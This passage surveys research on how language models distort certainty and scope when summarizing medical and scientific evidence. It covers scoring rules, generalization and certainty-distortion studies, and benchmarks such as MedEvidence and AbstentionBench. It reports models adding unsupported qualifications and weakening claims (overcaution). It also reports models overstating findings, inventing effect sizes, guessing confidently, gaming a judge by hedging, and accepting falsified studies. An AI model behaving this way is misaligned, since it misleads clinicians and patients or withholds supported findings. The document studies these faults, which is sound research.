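Here R is the reward, n_amb is the number of hedges, and n_free is an allowance that grows with the length of the caption. One hedge over the allowance cuts the reward by about 10%, and five cut it by about 39%. The aim is reasonable, because a model could otherwise raise its score by hedging every statement so that a judge never finds it wrong. But the list of hedges includes "probably" and "may", which GRADE uses for moderate and low certainty. If applied unchanged to research summaries, the formula would penalize some of them for reporting the certainty correctly.

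### When the right answer is itself uncertain

Kalai and colleagues' theory and scoring rule cover questions that have a right answer, which a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or leave unanswered. When reviewers find no trials, as with Euvichol, the right answer is to say that the evidence is missing.

Right-or-wrong grading can reward a statement of uncertainty if the answer key includes one. MedEvidence, for example, gives full marks for answering "insufficient data" when no trials address the question, and no marks for guessing an effect. Models still have an incentive to guess when they can't tell whether evidence is missing or unfamiliar to them.

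Kalai and colleagues extend their theory to longer answers by counting a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they add that degrees of hallucination would be more natural. Under this rule, an answer with ten independent details, each 95% likely to be right, has about a 40% chance of being an error. The rule treats an answer with one invented figure the same as an answer with ten, so once one detail is wrong, it gives no reason to leave out other invented details.

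The scoring rule works better if it treats each detail as a separate guess and counts a guess as correct when the evidence supports it. Suppose a model without the review is writing about two doses of Shanchol over two years. It gives a 95% probability that the evidence shows a reduction in cholera, an 80% probability that the certainty rating is moderate, and a 30% probability that the estimate is 64%. With a penalty of 3 for each unsupported detail, the average scores are as follows.

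| Detail | Chance that it is supported | Average score if included |
|---|---|---|
| The vaccine reduces cholera | 95% | 0.8 |
| The certainty is moderate | 80% | 0.2 |
| The estimate is 64% | 30% | −1.8 |

The best answer under this rule is "Two doses of Shanchol probably reduce cholera over two years", which omits the percentage but keeps the other two details. Under a rule that rewards completeness and ignores errors, the best answer would include all three.

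A scoring rule that gives 0 points for omission works for percentages, mechanisms and names, because a writer can leave them out without changing the rest of the sentence. It fails for hedges and conditions, because deleting "probably" or the follow-up period makes the claim stronger or broader. The rule would therefore not penalize overstated certainty or overgeneralization. A writer can avoid the stronger or broader claim only by adding words, for example by stating that the certainty rating is unknown.

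The mathematics of the error bound also changes for hedges. GRADE has only four ratings, so a question about the rating has three wrong answers where a birthday has 364. In the theorem on singletons, the term 2/min|E_c| becomes 2/3, and even if the training data gave every rating exactly once, the bound would guarantee an error rate of no more than a third. Kalai and colleagues have another theorem for multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain, which is close to the position of a writer who has to choose between "reduces", "probably reduces" and "may reduce". With C choices,

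err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same family could achieve on the task of judging validity. For four ratings, the multiplier is 1.5. If even the best model in the family mislabeled 20% of the items, every model in it would choose the wrong rating at least 30% of the time. Nobody has measured opt for certainty ratings. It may well be lower than for arbitrary facts, because ratings follow partly from features that a model can read in a paper, such as the width of an interval or disagreement between trials.

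## Testing whether a model keeps hedges and conditions

A tester can check whether a model keeps the limits on a finding by giving it the finding and asking for a restatement. The evidence is in the prompt, so missing information can't explain an error, and the tester only has to compare two texts. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often ten models broadened claims when summarizing papers. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models changed the certainty of scientific and medical sentences when rewriting them.

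### Setting up the test

Scope (how widely a claim applies) and certainty can change separately. The table gives four constructed restatements of a source sentence based on the cholera vaccine review: "In the trials, two doses of Shanchol probably reduced cholera over two years."

| Constructed restatement | Scope | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| "In the trials, two doses of Shanchol reduced cholera over two years." | Same | Higher |
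| "In the trials, two doses of Shanchol might have reduced cholera over two years." | Same | Lower |
| "Shanchol probably reduces cholera." | Broader | Same |
| "In the trials, Shanchol probably reduced cholera." | Broader | Same |

Belem and colleagues' method should flag the first two restatements. Peters and Chin-Yee's should flag the third, because it turns a past result into a general statement in the present tense. Neither is designed to catch the last one, which drops the number of doses and the follow-up but keeps "probably" and the past tense. To test for conditions, a tester should therefore list them for each source sentence beforehand and mark which ones the restatement keeps.

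The source sentences should range from tentative to confident. A model can hardly strengthen a sentence that is already certain, so a sample with few hedges will hide certainty inflation. It also helps to use texts from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, since later ones may have been written with a model's help. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts of machine-learning papers from before and after language models came into use. Hedging words fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words stayed level. This fits the idea that models strip hedges from drafts, although a word count can't establish the cause. The drawback of older texts is that the models being tested have probably seen them in training.

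The tester should word the request as plainly as an ordinary user would, because small changes in wording affect the results. The tester should also record the request, the model's version, the date and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is).

For certainty, Belem and colleagues define the change between an original text x_o and the model's version x_M as

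δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o)

where c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. Certainty distortion, or CD, is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero:

CD = (number of pairs with δ ≠ 0) / (number of pairs)

The team also counts increases and decreases separately, since a total can't show which way a model leans.

Scoring each text alone and subtracting the scores doesn't work well. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to the same sentence with "strongly support". Belem and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts side by side. It saw them as Text A and Text B, wasn't told which was the original, and chose from five options ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". Because such judges can favor a text for its position, the model judged every pair twice, the second time with the order reversed. If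 both verdicts favored the same text but differed in strength, the team kept the weaker one. If they favored different texts, the team counted the pair as a tie.

### Checking the judge

One way to check a judge is to give it sentence pairs with a known answer. Belem and colleagues had models edit scientific sentences to sound more certain, less certain or the same, and tried an early version of the judge on 100 pairs of each kind. It detected 99 of the decreases and 91 of the increases. For the pairs meant to match, it reported a change in 13 and gave inconsistent verdicts on another 25. If the final version has a similar rate of false alarms, a measured distortion of about 10% could be mostly the judge's error.

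The team also compared the judge's verdicts with human ratings. After exclusions, 129 participants each rated 20 pairs from a pool of 240, or about eleven ratings per pair. Participants agreed poorly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, while a single participant's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is therefore a better guide to the average reader than one randomly chosen reader would be, but a single reader is a poor guide. For the same reason, having one colleague check the judge's verdicts does little to validate them.

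Agreement on scope was much higher, ranging from 0.79 to 0.95 on a similar scale. Two experts coded the texts for Peters and Chin-Yee, and a third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them. The study's criteria rest largely on grammar, which people can apply consistently, but that consistency doesn't show that the criteria capture what matters.

### Broader claims in summaries

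Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts and 600 summaries of 100 full-length clinical articles. Half the abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature* and *Science*. They coded a text as "generalized" if any of its claims about results was of one of three kinds:

- Generics, which are present-tense claims about a whole category with no quantifier such as "many" or "75%". Their example is "parental warmth is protective".
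- Present-tense claims, which extend a result beyond the sample that the researchers studied.
- Action-guiding claims, which turn a result into a recommendation, such as "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients".

In one case, the original abstract concluded that dulaglutide, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, was better than placebo at improving blood sugar control through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the comparison with placebo and the duration, and added a claim about safety that wasn't in the original conclusion.

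Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized claim. The table shows how much higher that share was among the summaries, in percentage points. The simple prompt only asked for a summary. The step-by-step prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work through the problem in steps, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
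|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31 | | |
| Claude 2 | −1 | | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | | |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | | |

The choice of model mattered a great deal. Among the six newer models, which the researchers tested in March 2025, at most 7% of summaries made the opposite error of narrowing a broad claim.

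Two of the study's conclusions about particular models are less well supported than they appear. Peters and Chin-Yee report that newer models tended to do worse. This is true of ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, but with the simple prompt DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4.5 did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2. The researchers also report that ChatGPT-4.5 differed significantly from the abstracts and Claude models did not. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 are one point apart in the table, and their p-values, 0.064 and 0.047, fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. Neither meets the stricter 0.025 threshold the researchers set for this analysis.

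Medical experts write short summaries of new studies for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. Their summaries of the full-length articles did not contain generalized claims significantly more often than the articles themselves, whereas the models' summaries did. The odds ratio for the models' summaries relative to the experts' was 4.85 (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

An odds ratio of 4.85 compares odds, so it overstates how many times as common such claims were. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, the odds would be 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08, or about 68% of summaries, a little over twice as many. The figure also averages systems with very different results. The study's coefficients imply odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo or ChatGPT-4, and none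 came from Claude.

### Whether a change of tense is an error

The study's headline figures in effect measure how often models switched from past to present tense. For the older models, Peters and Chin-Yee counted how many summaries introduced a generalized claim where the abstract had none, and how many moved from past to present tense. The two counts are identical for every model and prompt; for GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt, both are 41 out of 200. This is probably because generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations nearly always are.

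Changing a conclusion from the past tense to the present seems to make readers apply it slightly more broadly. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each participant saw some as generics, some in the past tense and some with a hedge, and rated how widely each applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Ratings were 0.36 points lower for the past tense than for the generic. The effect was stronger among psychologists and biomedical researchers than among laypeople, and an earlier study of laypeople found no difference, so the change may have the least effect on the readers who most need protection from overbroad claims.

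The present tense is often correct. GRADE's wording for high and moderate certainty ("reduces" and "probably reduces") is in the present tense, so it would count as generalized under Peters and Chin-Yee's coding. They acknowledge that generalizing can be justified, and they did not assess whether the evidence warranted the broader claims. They argue that a requested summary should keep the scope of the original text. That is reasonable for a summary of a single trial, where the past tense may be deliberate. An answer that draws on several trials would understate what is known if it avoided the present tense altogether.

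Counting changes of tense can also hide a more serious change. One abstract reported that, among women with a history of gestational diabetes, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The study lists this as a change of tense, but the new wording also turns an association into a cause, which none of the study's three categories covers. A tester would learn more by recording tense, dropped conditions and causal wording separately.

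Leaving these judgments to a model without checking it against people would be risky. Peters and colleagues gave the same conclusions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Compared with laypeople, the models rated the generics as applying more widely, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them as applying less widely. When asked for the best way to report a significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of people chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% chose the version without a hedge. ChatGPT-5 chose that version 52% of the time.

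### Changes in certainty

Belem and colleagues used 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them from a set that a classifier had labeled uncertain. The models paraphrased the scientific findings or rewrote them as a *New York Times* journalist might. They paraphrased the radiology sentences or simplified them for a patient. The table shows the share of outputs that changed the certainty of the source. The last two columns give the number of increases divided by the number of decreases, so a figure above 1 means the model increased certainty more often than it reduced it.

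| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Ratio, science | Ratio, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
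| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of these changes were slight. Counting only the verdicts "clearly more certain" and "clearly less certain" lowers the rates for news rewriting from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still inflated certainty more often than they deflated it. The 75% figure needs context when quoted, because it includes any difference the judge noticed.

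One source said that studies "provide evidence that" growth factors can help wounds regenerate, and the news rewrite said "Scientists have discovered that" they do. Such wording is normal in journalism, so asking for a news story may explain part of the high rate for news, but it can't explain the lost hedges in paraphrases. Another source said that happiness after a birth "may be" strongest the first time, and Gemini's paraphrase said that it "is".

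Both studies tested Llama 3.3, and its results show that a model's good result on either scope or certainty is little evidence of a good result on the other. It broadened more claims than any other model in Peters and Chin-Yee's test. In Belem and colleagues' test, it weakened scientific claims about as often as it strengthened them, and weakened radiology findings more often.

The models changed the certainty of tentative findings most often. All except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the scientific findings in the least certain quarter, but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of those in the most certain quarter. The rate for tentative findings is more relevant to questions about unsettled evidence, and an average over all sentences understates it.

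The team tested whether models inflate certainty because they cut hedges to save words, or because they replace the source's view with their own. Shorter outputs were more likely to inflate certainty, but even among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models raised the certainty of about half. The team also asked the models whether they agreed with each scientific claim, and found no meaningful relationship between their agreement and the change in certainty (a correlation of about −0.1), so the models do not seem to be substituting their own views. Preference training is another possible cause, but the study did not test it.

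The researchers extended the test to whole documents, including 500 abstracts that the models paraphrased or summarized in one sentence. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the matched claims in the abstracts, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The rates were 2% to 5% for whole radiology findings. These figures are preliminary because the team has not validated the document-level judge against human judgments.

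### Repeated rewriting and larger models

A finding may be rewritten several times, for instance from a paper into a summary and then into a slide. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output for five rounds and compared every version with the original. Most of the change to scientific findings came in the first round, but the change to radiology sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. One sentence went from "There could be tiny pleural effusions" to "may be present" and then "are present".

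Each step in that series is small enough to pass a comparison with the previous version, so a tester should always compare with the original source. The difference between the two domains may arise because the radiology sentences had more hedges to lose, with 4.84 hedging words per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings.

Larger models still distorted certainty. In news rewriting, the distortion rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The smallest GPT-5.4 model changed certainty in 44.3% of rewrites, raising it in 23.2% and lowering it in 21.1%. The largest changed it in 46.1%, but mostly by lowering it, which it did in 31% of rewrites while raising it in 15.1%. Model size made no consistent difference on radiology paraphrases.

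### How often people do the same

People also inflate findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies of press releases, news and social media as suggesting that about 30% of findings are stated more strongly by the time they reach the public. Their own judge detected a change of certainty in 23.9% of the human-written news sentences paired with their scientific findings, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites. The comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists had more context than one sentence and were not asked to restate it. It does suggest that the models change certainty more often than the science journalism they learned from.

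The fair comparison for a model is whoever would otherwise have written the text. The *Journal Watch* summaries set a higher human standard, but they are written by experts for doctors, and a university press office works under different pressures. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the press release for Peters and Chin-Yee's study, states that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study measured whether conclusions were broader than the source, not whether they were wrong, and the 73% figure comes from one model with one prompt, so the release makes the kind of change that the study criticizes.

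### Asking for accuracy

Asking a model to be careful has had mixed results. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalized claim by a factor of 1.90 (interval 1.11 to 3.26) compared with the simple prompt. With the accuracy prompt, DeepSeek's excess of generalized claims over the medical abstracts rose from 26 to 67 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Claude's change amounts to 7 summaries out of 100 and may be chance, but DeepSeek's change of 41 summaries is much too large to be chance.

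Nobody knows why the prompt backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of something more after being told not to, but they did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the word "inaccuracies" in the prompt is too vague. A model can keep every number right and still change "was" to "is", so the instruction doesn't specify the fault the researchers were counting.

Belem and colleagues used more specific prompts, adding instructions to preserve the meaning, then not to hallucinate, then to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewriting, averaged over the five models. The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty proportionally, so the models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The third instruction removed most of that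 imbalance. In paraphrases, the share with raised certainty fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while the share with lowered certainty fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%.

If summaries overstate and understate findings equally often, the errors partly cancel out for somebody who studies thousands of them. But any one summary still has about a 40% chance of stating the finding either more firmly or less firmly than the source does. The instruction takes little effort to add and is worth including, but readers still need to compare the summary with the source.

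Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend telling models to report results in the past tense. They did not test this, and their own measure would be a poor test because a model that followed the instruction would score well almost automatically, even if it dropped every dose and duration.

### Temperature

The two studies seem to disagree about temperature. At a temperature of 0, a model picks the most probable token at each step, and higher settings let it pick less probable ones more often. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized claim were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, and advised a low setting for important summaries. Belem and colleagues compared 0 with 1 and found that certainty distortion was 9% to 20% higher at 0, depending on the model. Most of the additional changes increased certainty.

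The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The first counted broad claims in summaries of whole abstracts, and the second counted changes of certainty in single sentences. The models and comparison settings were also mostly different. Both results could be explained if a temperature of 0 makes a model use its most probable wording more consistently. This would keep a summary in the abstract's past tense if that is the most probable wording, but it would also change "may be" to "is" every time if that is the most probable paraphrase. Neither team tested this explanation. For now, no temperature setting is safe for both scope and certainty, and many chatbots don't let users change the temperature.

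### Newer models and excess caution

Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026, and some of those have the opposite fault of adding qualifications that the source does not support. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT so that each would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analyze results, the originals had 0.04 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's revisions and 1.30 in GPT-6 Astra's. Across all the paragraphs, GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted 0.4%.

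The number of unsupported qualifications depended mostly on the prompt. No model added any when asked only to polish the text. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of review, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as it did for peer review. In early 2025, a request for accuracy made several models broaden their claims, while in 2026 a similar request made a newer model add unsupported qualifications. The tasks differ too much to show a trend, but an accuracy prompt that worked on one model needs to be retested on the next.

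A hedge that a model adds can be an unsupported detail or a correction. Two doctoral students checked a sample of the changes against the full papers. Of 60 added qualifications, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Both considered 18 changes to be retractions, all by GPT-6 Astra, and they agreed that 13 of these were warranted and 1 was unnecessary. A test that uses the source as its standard would count all 18 as distortions. When a model lowers the certainty of a claim, the tester therefore has to check whether the source overstated it.

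## Testing how a model handles weak, conflicting or missing evidence

When a model summarizes one trial, it can copy the researchers' hedged wording. Drawing a conclusion from several trials is harder because the model has to judge whether they agree, how much to trust each one and whether they address the question at all. To test this, researchers give a model the studies behind a systematic review, but not the review itself, and compare the model's conclusion with the reviewers'.

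### The five verdicts

MedEvidence, the benchmark that Polzak and colleagues built from Cochrane reviews, reduces each conclusion to one of five answers. One question is whether the risk of cholera after two years is higher, lower or the same with two doses of Dukoral compared with a placebo. The model reads the studies, gives its reasoning and answers "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The last three are easy to confuse, because a reader could sum up any of them as "the research didn't show an effect".

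| Verdict | When it applies | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | The reviewers analyzed the data and reported no difference, or no significant difference. | Three trials compared closing a hole in the heart with drug treatment. None found a significant benefit in its main analysis. |
| Uncertain effect | The reviewers had data but considered them too uncertain to show whether there is an effect. | In a trial with 87 infants, two in one group and none in the other developed a serious bowel disease. |
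| Insufficient data | The reviewers found no study with enough data to analyze. | Three studies of computerized cognitive training measured mental and physical performance but not quality of life. |

For the effectiveness of Euvichol, the verdict based on the cholera review would be "insufficient data".

In MedEvidence, "higher" and "lower" cover both firm and hedged conclusions, so "reduces" and "may reduce" both count as "lower". A model can therefore get full marks while overstating the certainty of every effect it reports.

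### What MedEvidence found

Three annotators wrote 284 questions from 100 reviews published between 2014 and 2024. They kept a question only if the available studies carried at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis, so that a model had most of the evidence the reviewers used. The reviews drew on 329 studies, and the models received the full text of 114 and the abstracts of the rest.

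Of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of its verdicts correct (interval 56.4% to 68.5%), followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. A model that answered "no difference" every time would have scored about 33%. The scoring program required an exact match, so some of the errors were only in format. On one question, DeepSeek V3 got no credit for the correct answer, "lower", because it put asterisks around the word. But format doesn't explain most of the errors, since the models averaged only 58.1% correct even among answers in a valid format.

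Recall is the share of questions with a given correct verdict that a model answers correctly. It was highest for "higher" and "lower" and lowest for "uncertain effect", on which every model did poorly. Models rarely chose "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference".

Accuracy also depended on whether the individual studies supported the reviewers' verdict. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when all of them did and on 41% when none did. Reviewers can reach a verdict that none of the studies supports if they distrust a study's result or analyze its data differently. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models are not skeptical enough of what they read. Part of this gap comes from the method, however, because the team decided whether a study agreed with the review by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. The questions with full agreement are therefore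 ones that DeepSeek V3 could already answer correctly from any single study. The models also did better when the reviewers themselves rated the evidence as more certain, and that comparison doesn't have this problem.

The models' accuracy still fell as the evidence became less certain, even when a longer prompt told them to act as a Cochrane author, record each study's design and population, and grade it on a standard scale. The longer prompt improved the five weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20%. Extra training on medical text usually made models worse, reasoning models did not consistently do better than others, and size made little difference beyond 70 billion parameters. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on the leading models of 2026.

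### A question that every model got wrong

Question 198 compares two policies for pupils who had been in contact with somebody infected with the coronavirus: taking daily tests and staying at school, or isolating at home for ten days. The question is whether the rate of infection is higher, lower or the same with daily testing. The evidence was a single randomized trial. *Study‐design in pandemics* describes what appears to be this trial, which assigned 201 English secondary schools and colleges to one policy or the other in spring 2021. The researchers wanted to find out whether daily testing was "non-inferior", which they defined as raising infections by less than 50%.

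For infections with symptoms, the ratio between the two groups was 0.96, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22. The data therefore fit anything from a 25% reduction to a 22% increase. Because 22% is well under the 50% limit, the researchers could conclude that daily testing was non-inferior, though the data don't rule out a smaller increase.

The Cochrane reviewers' verdict was "uncertain effect". They pointed to the wide interval and to missing data, since test results for staff were available for only 76% of the schools that used isolation and 83% of those that used daily testing. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing the ratio of 0.96 and the conclusion of non-inferiority but not mentioning the missing data. It also relied on the figure for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

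The reviewers' verdict is open to dispute. Another Cochrane review, *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, gives the same ratio and interval for what seems to be the same trial, and reports that the results "suggested no difference between the two treatment arms". The two reviews may have analyzed different outcomes, but a model that copied the second review's wording would have lost the mark. DeepSeek V3's use of the wrong outcome is the clearer error.

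### How a wrong verdict leads to unsupported detail

The trial with 87 infants compared routine measurement of the milk left in an infant's stomach with measurement only when there were signs of trouble. Two infants in the routine group and none in the other developed necrotizing enterocolitis, the bowel disease. The reviewers' verdict was "uncertain effect", and DeepSeek V3 was the only model to agree. Suppose that a model had decided on "higher" instead:

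> Constructed example: Routinely measuring stomach contents more than doubles the risk of necrotizing enterocolitis, probably because repeated suction irritates the stomach.

Readers who learn that a risk is higher will want to know by how much and why, while an answer of "uncertain" doesn't need those details. The trial had two cases in one group and none in the other, which gives no usable ratio and can't establish a mechanism, so a model that includes a size and a cause has to invent them.

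A model can also give a wrong verdict and cite a real figure that doesn't support it. In a trial of methylphenidate for fatigue in Parkinson's disease, fatigue fell in both groups, but the fall was significant only in the group that took the drug. DeepSeek V3 answered that fatigue was lower with the drug and cited the p-value. But that p-value came from comparing the treated patients' scores with their own earlier scores. The reviewers compared the improvement in the two groups and found no difference. All 24 models got this question wrong.

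The cholera question shows the same problem. One of the two Dukoral trials reported 86% protection over an average of 18 weeks. The other reported −4% after two doses and 61% after a booster. DeepSeek V3 compared two doses with three, overlooked the placebo, and answered that the risk of cholera was "higher". Fifteen of the 24 models correctly answered "lower". Every percentage in DeepSeek V3's answer came from the trials, so a checker who only looked up the numbers would have missed the error.

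Systems also invent effect sizes in practice. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, read 20 logs of systems that search the web and write a conclusion. In 18 of them, the system made errors in combining the evidence, for example by overstating "very uncertain" evidence or reporting an effect size that was in none of the sources it had found. It is plausible that overstating the evidence leads a system to invent effect sizes, but 20 logs can't establish this, and the link hasn't been measured.

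### Conflicting and false studies

When studies conflict, reviewers usually try to pool them, but DeepSeek V3's explanations on MedEvidence tend to list the results. On a question about drainage after surgery, one trial had mixed results and another found no significant difference. The reviewers pooled the two and reported no difference, while DeepSeek V3 described the conflict and answered "uncertain effect". Disagreement between studies doesn't always leave the overall result uncertain, so a model can also be too cautious.

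Sources may also conflict because some are out of date. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) tests how models handle this, with questions taken from Australian medicine leaflets and PubMed abstracts from different years. It concludes that choosing documents by their similarity to the question isn't enough, because a similar document may contradict current advice.

A harsher test uses falsified evidence. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, asked seven models to write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses (reviews that pool results statistically) from the abstracts of the original studies. Other models scored the conclusions from 0 to 5. The best score was 3.17, whether the models received the real abstracts or abstracts found by a search. When the team reversed the findings in the abstracts, every model scored between 0.98 and 1.19. Each had scored higher from the title alone, so the false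 abstracts overrode some relevant knowledge that the models already had.

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) made the falsification easier to notice by replacing the treatment in 203 MedEvidence questions that had a definite answer, and in the accompanying studies, with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison. The nine models often answered "uncertain" when they weren't given the studies, but when they were, they mostly gave the answer that was correct for the original treatment, even if the replacement was mustard gas. A prompt that encouraged skepticism helped only a little, and even with it, the false treatments raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model.

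A model can reasonably accept a trial of a drug with an unfamiliar name, since new drugs have unfamiliar names, but it can't reasonably accept a SIM card as a treatment. One model suggested that the SIM card might be a flat, "possibly absorbable" material, an unsupported detail that made bad evidence seem plausible.

### Missing information and unanswerable questions

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. The first experiment added warnings to the questions, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. The second replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

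| Model | Confidence, no warning | Confidence, strongest warning | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence, correct option removed | Wrong and highly confident, correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 79.8% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 89.5% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 86.0% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.7% | 97.1% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
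| Llama 3 8B | 90.8% | 89.5% | 15.6% | 97.0% | |

"Highly confident" means a stated confidence above 80%. The last cell is empty because the study's figures for Llama contradict each other. The study reports a higher rate of highly confident errors (82.8%) than of all errors (79.8%).

The warnings barely changed the models' confidence, which the researchers interpret as a failure to recognize uncertainty. But the team added the warnings without removing anything from the questions, and accuracy stayed about the same, although the paper's abstract reports a drop. A model that ignored the warnings and kept its confidence was arguably right to do so. Mistral, however, was overconfident even without a warning, with nearly 99% confidence and only half its answers correct.

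The second experiment is more informative, but it doesn't test missing clinical facts either, because the case description was still complete and only the right option had been removed. A model that could identify the right answer from the description might reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false and choose the nearest alternative. GPT-5 declined only half as often as GPT-4o but was much less confident in its wrong answers. Which model is safer depends on whether the user sees the confidence figure.

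Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested a wider range of unanswerable questions, over 35,000 of them from 20 datasets. The questions fall into six groups:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the background information lacks a necessary fact
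- the question doesn't make clear what the user wants

A response counted as abstention if it admitted a lack of knowledge, added a caveat or pointed out what was unanswerable. The 20 models handled questions with no known answer fairly well but struggled with the rest. Recall was almost perfect on one set of famous unknowns and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. A question about Euvichol looks like an ordinary request for a figure, so a model's good result on famous unknowns may be a poor predictor of how it would handle that question.

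A comparison of two reasoning models with the models they came from found that training to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally left abstention unchanged or made it worse. These results fit the explanation that training rewards guessing. The models' reasoning often included doubt, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally recognize that a problem is unsolvable and still not decline to answer it.

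A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. All the models tested in AbstentionBench date from early 2025 or before. Another model classified the answers as abstentions or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time in a check.

### Free-text answers and newer models

When Mo and colleagues withheld the studies, models expressed uncertainty less often in free text than when they chose from five options that included "uncertain". Most users don't give a model a list of options, so fixed-choice tests may make models look more cautious than they are in ordinary use.

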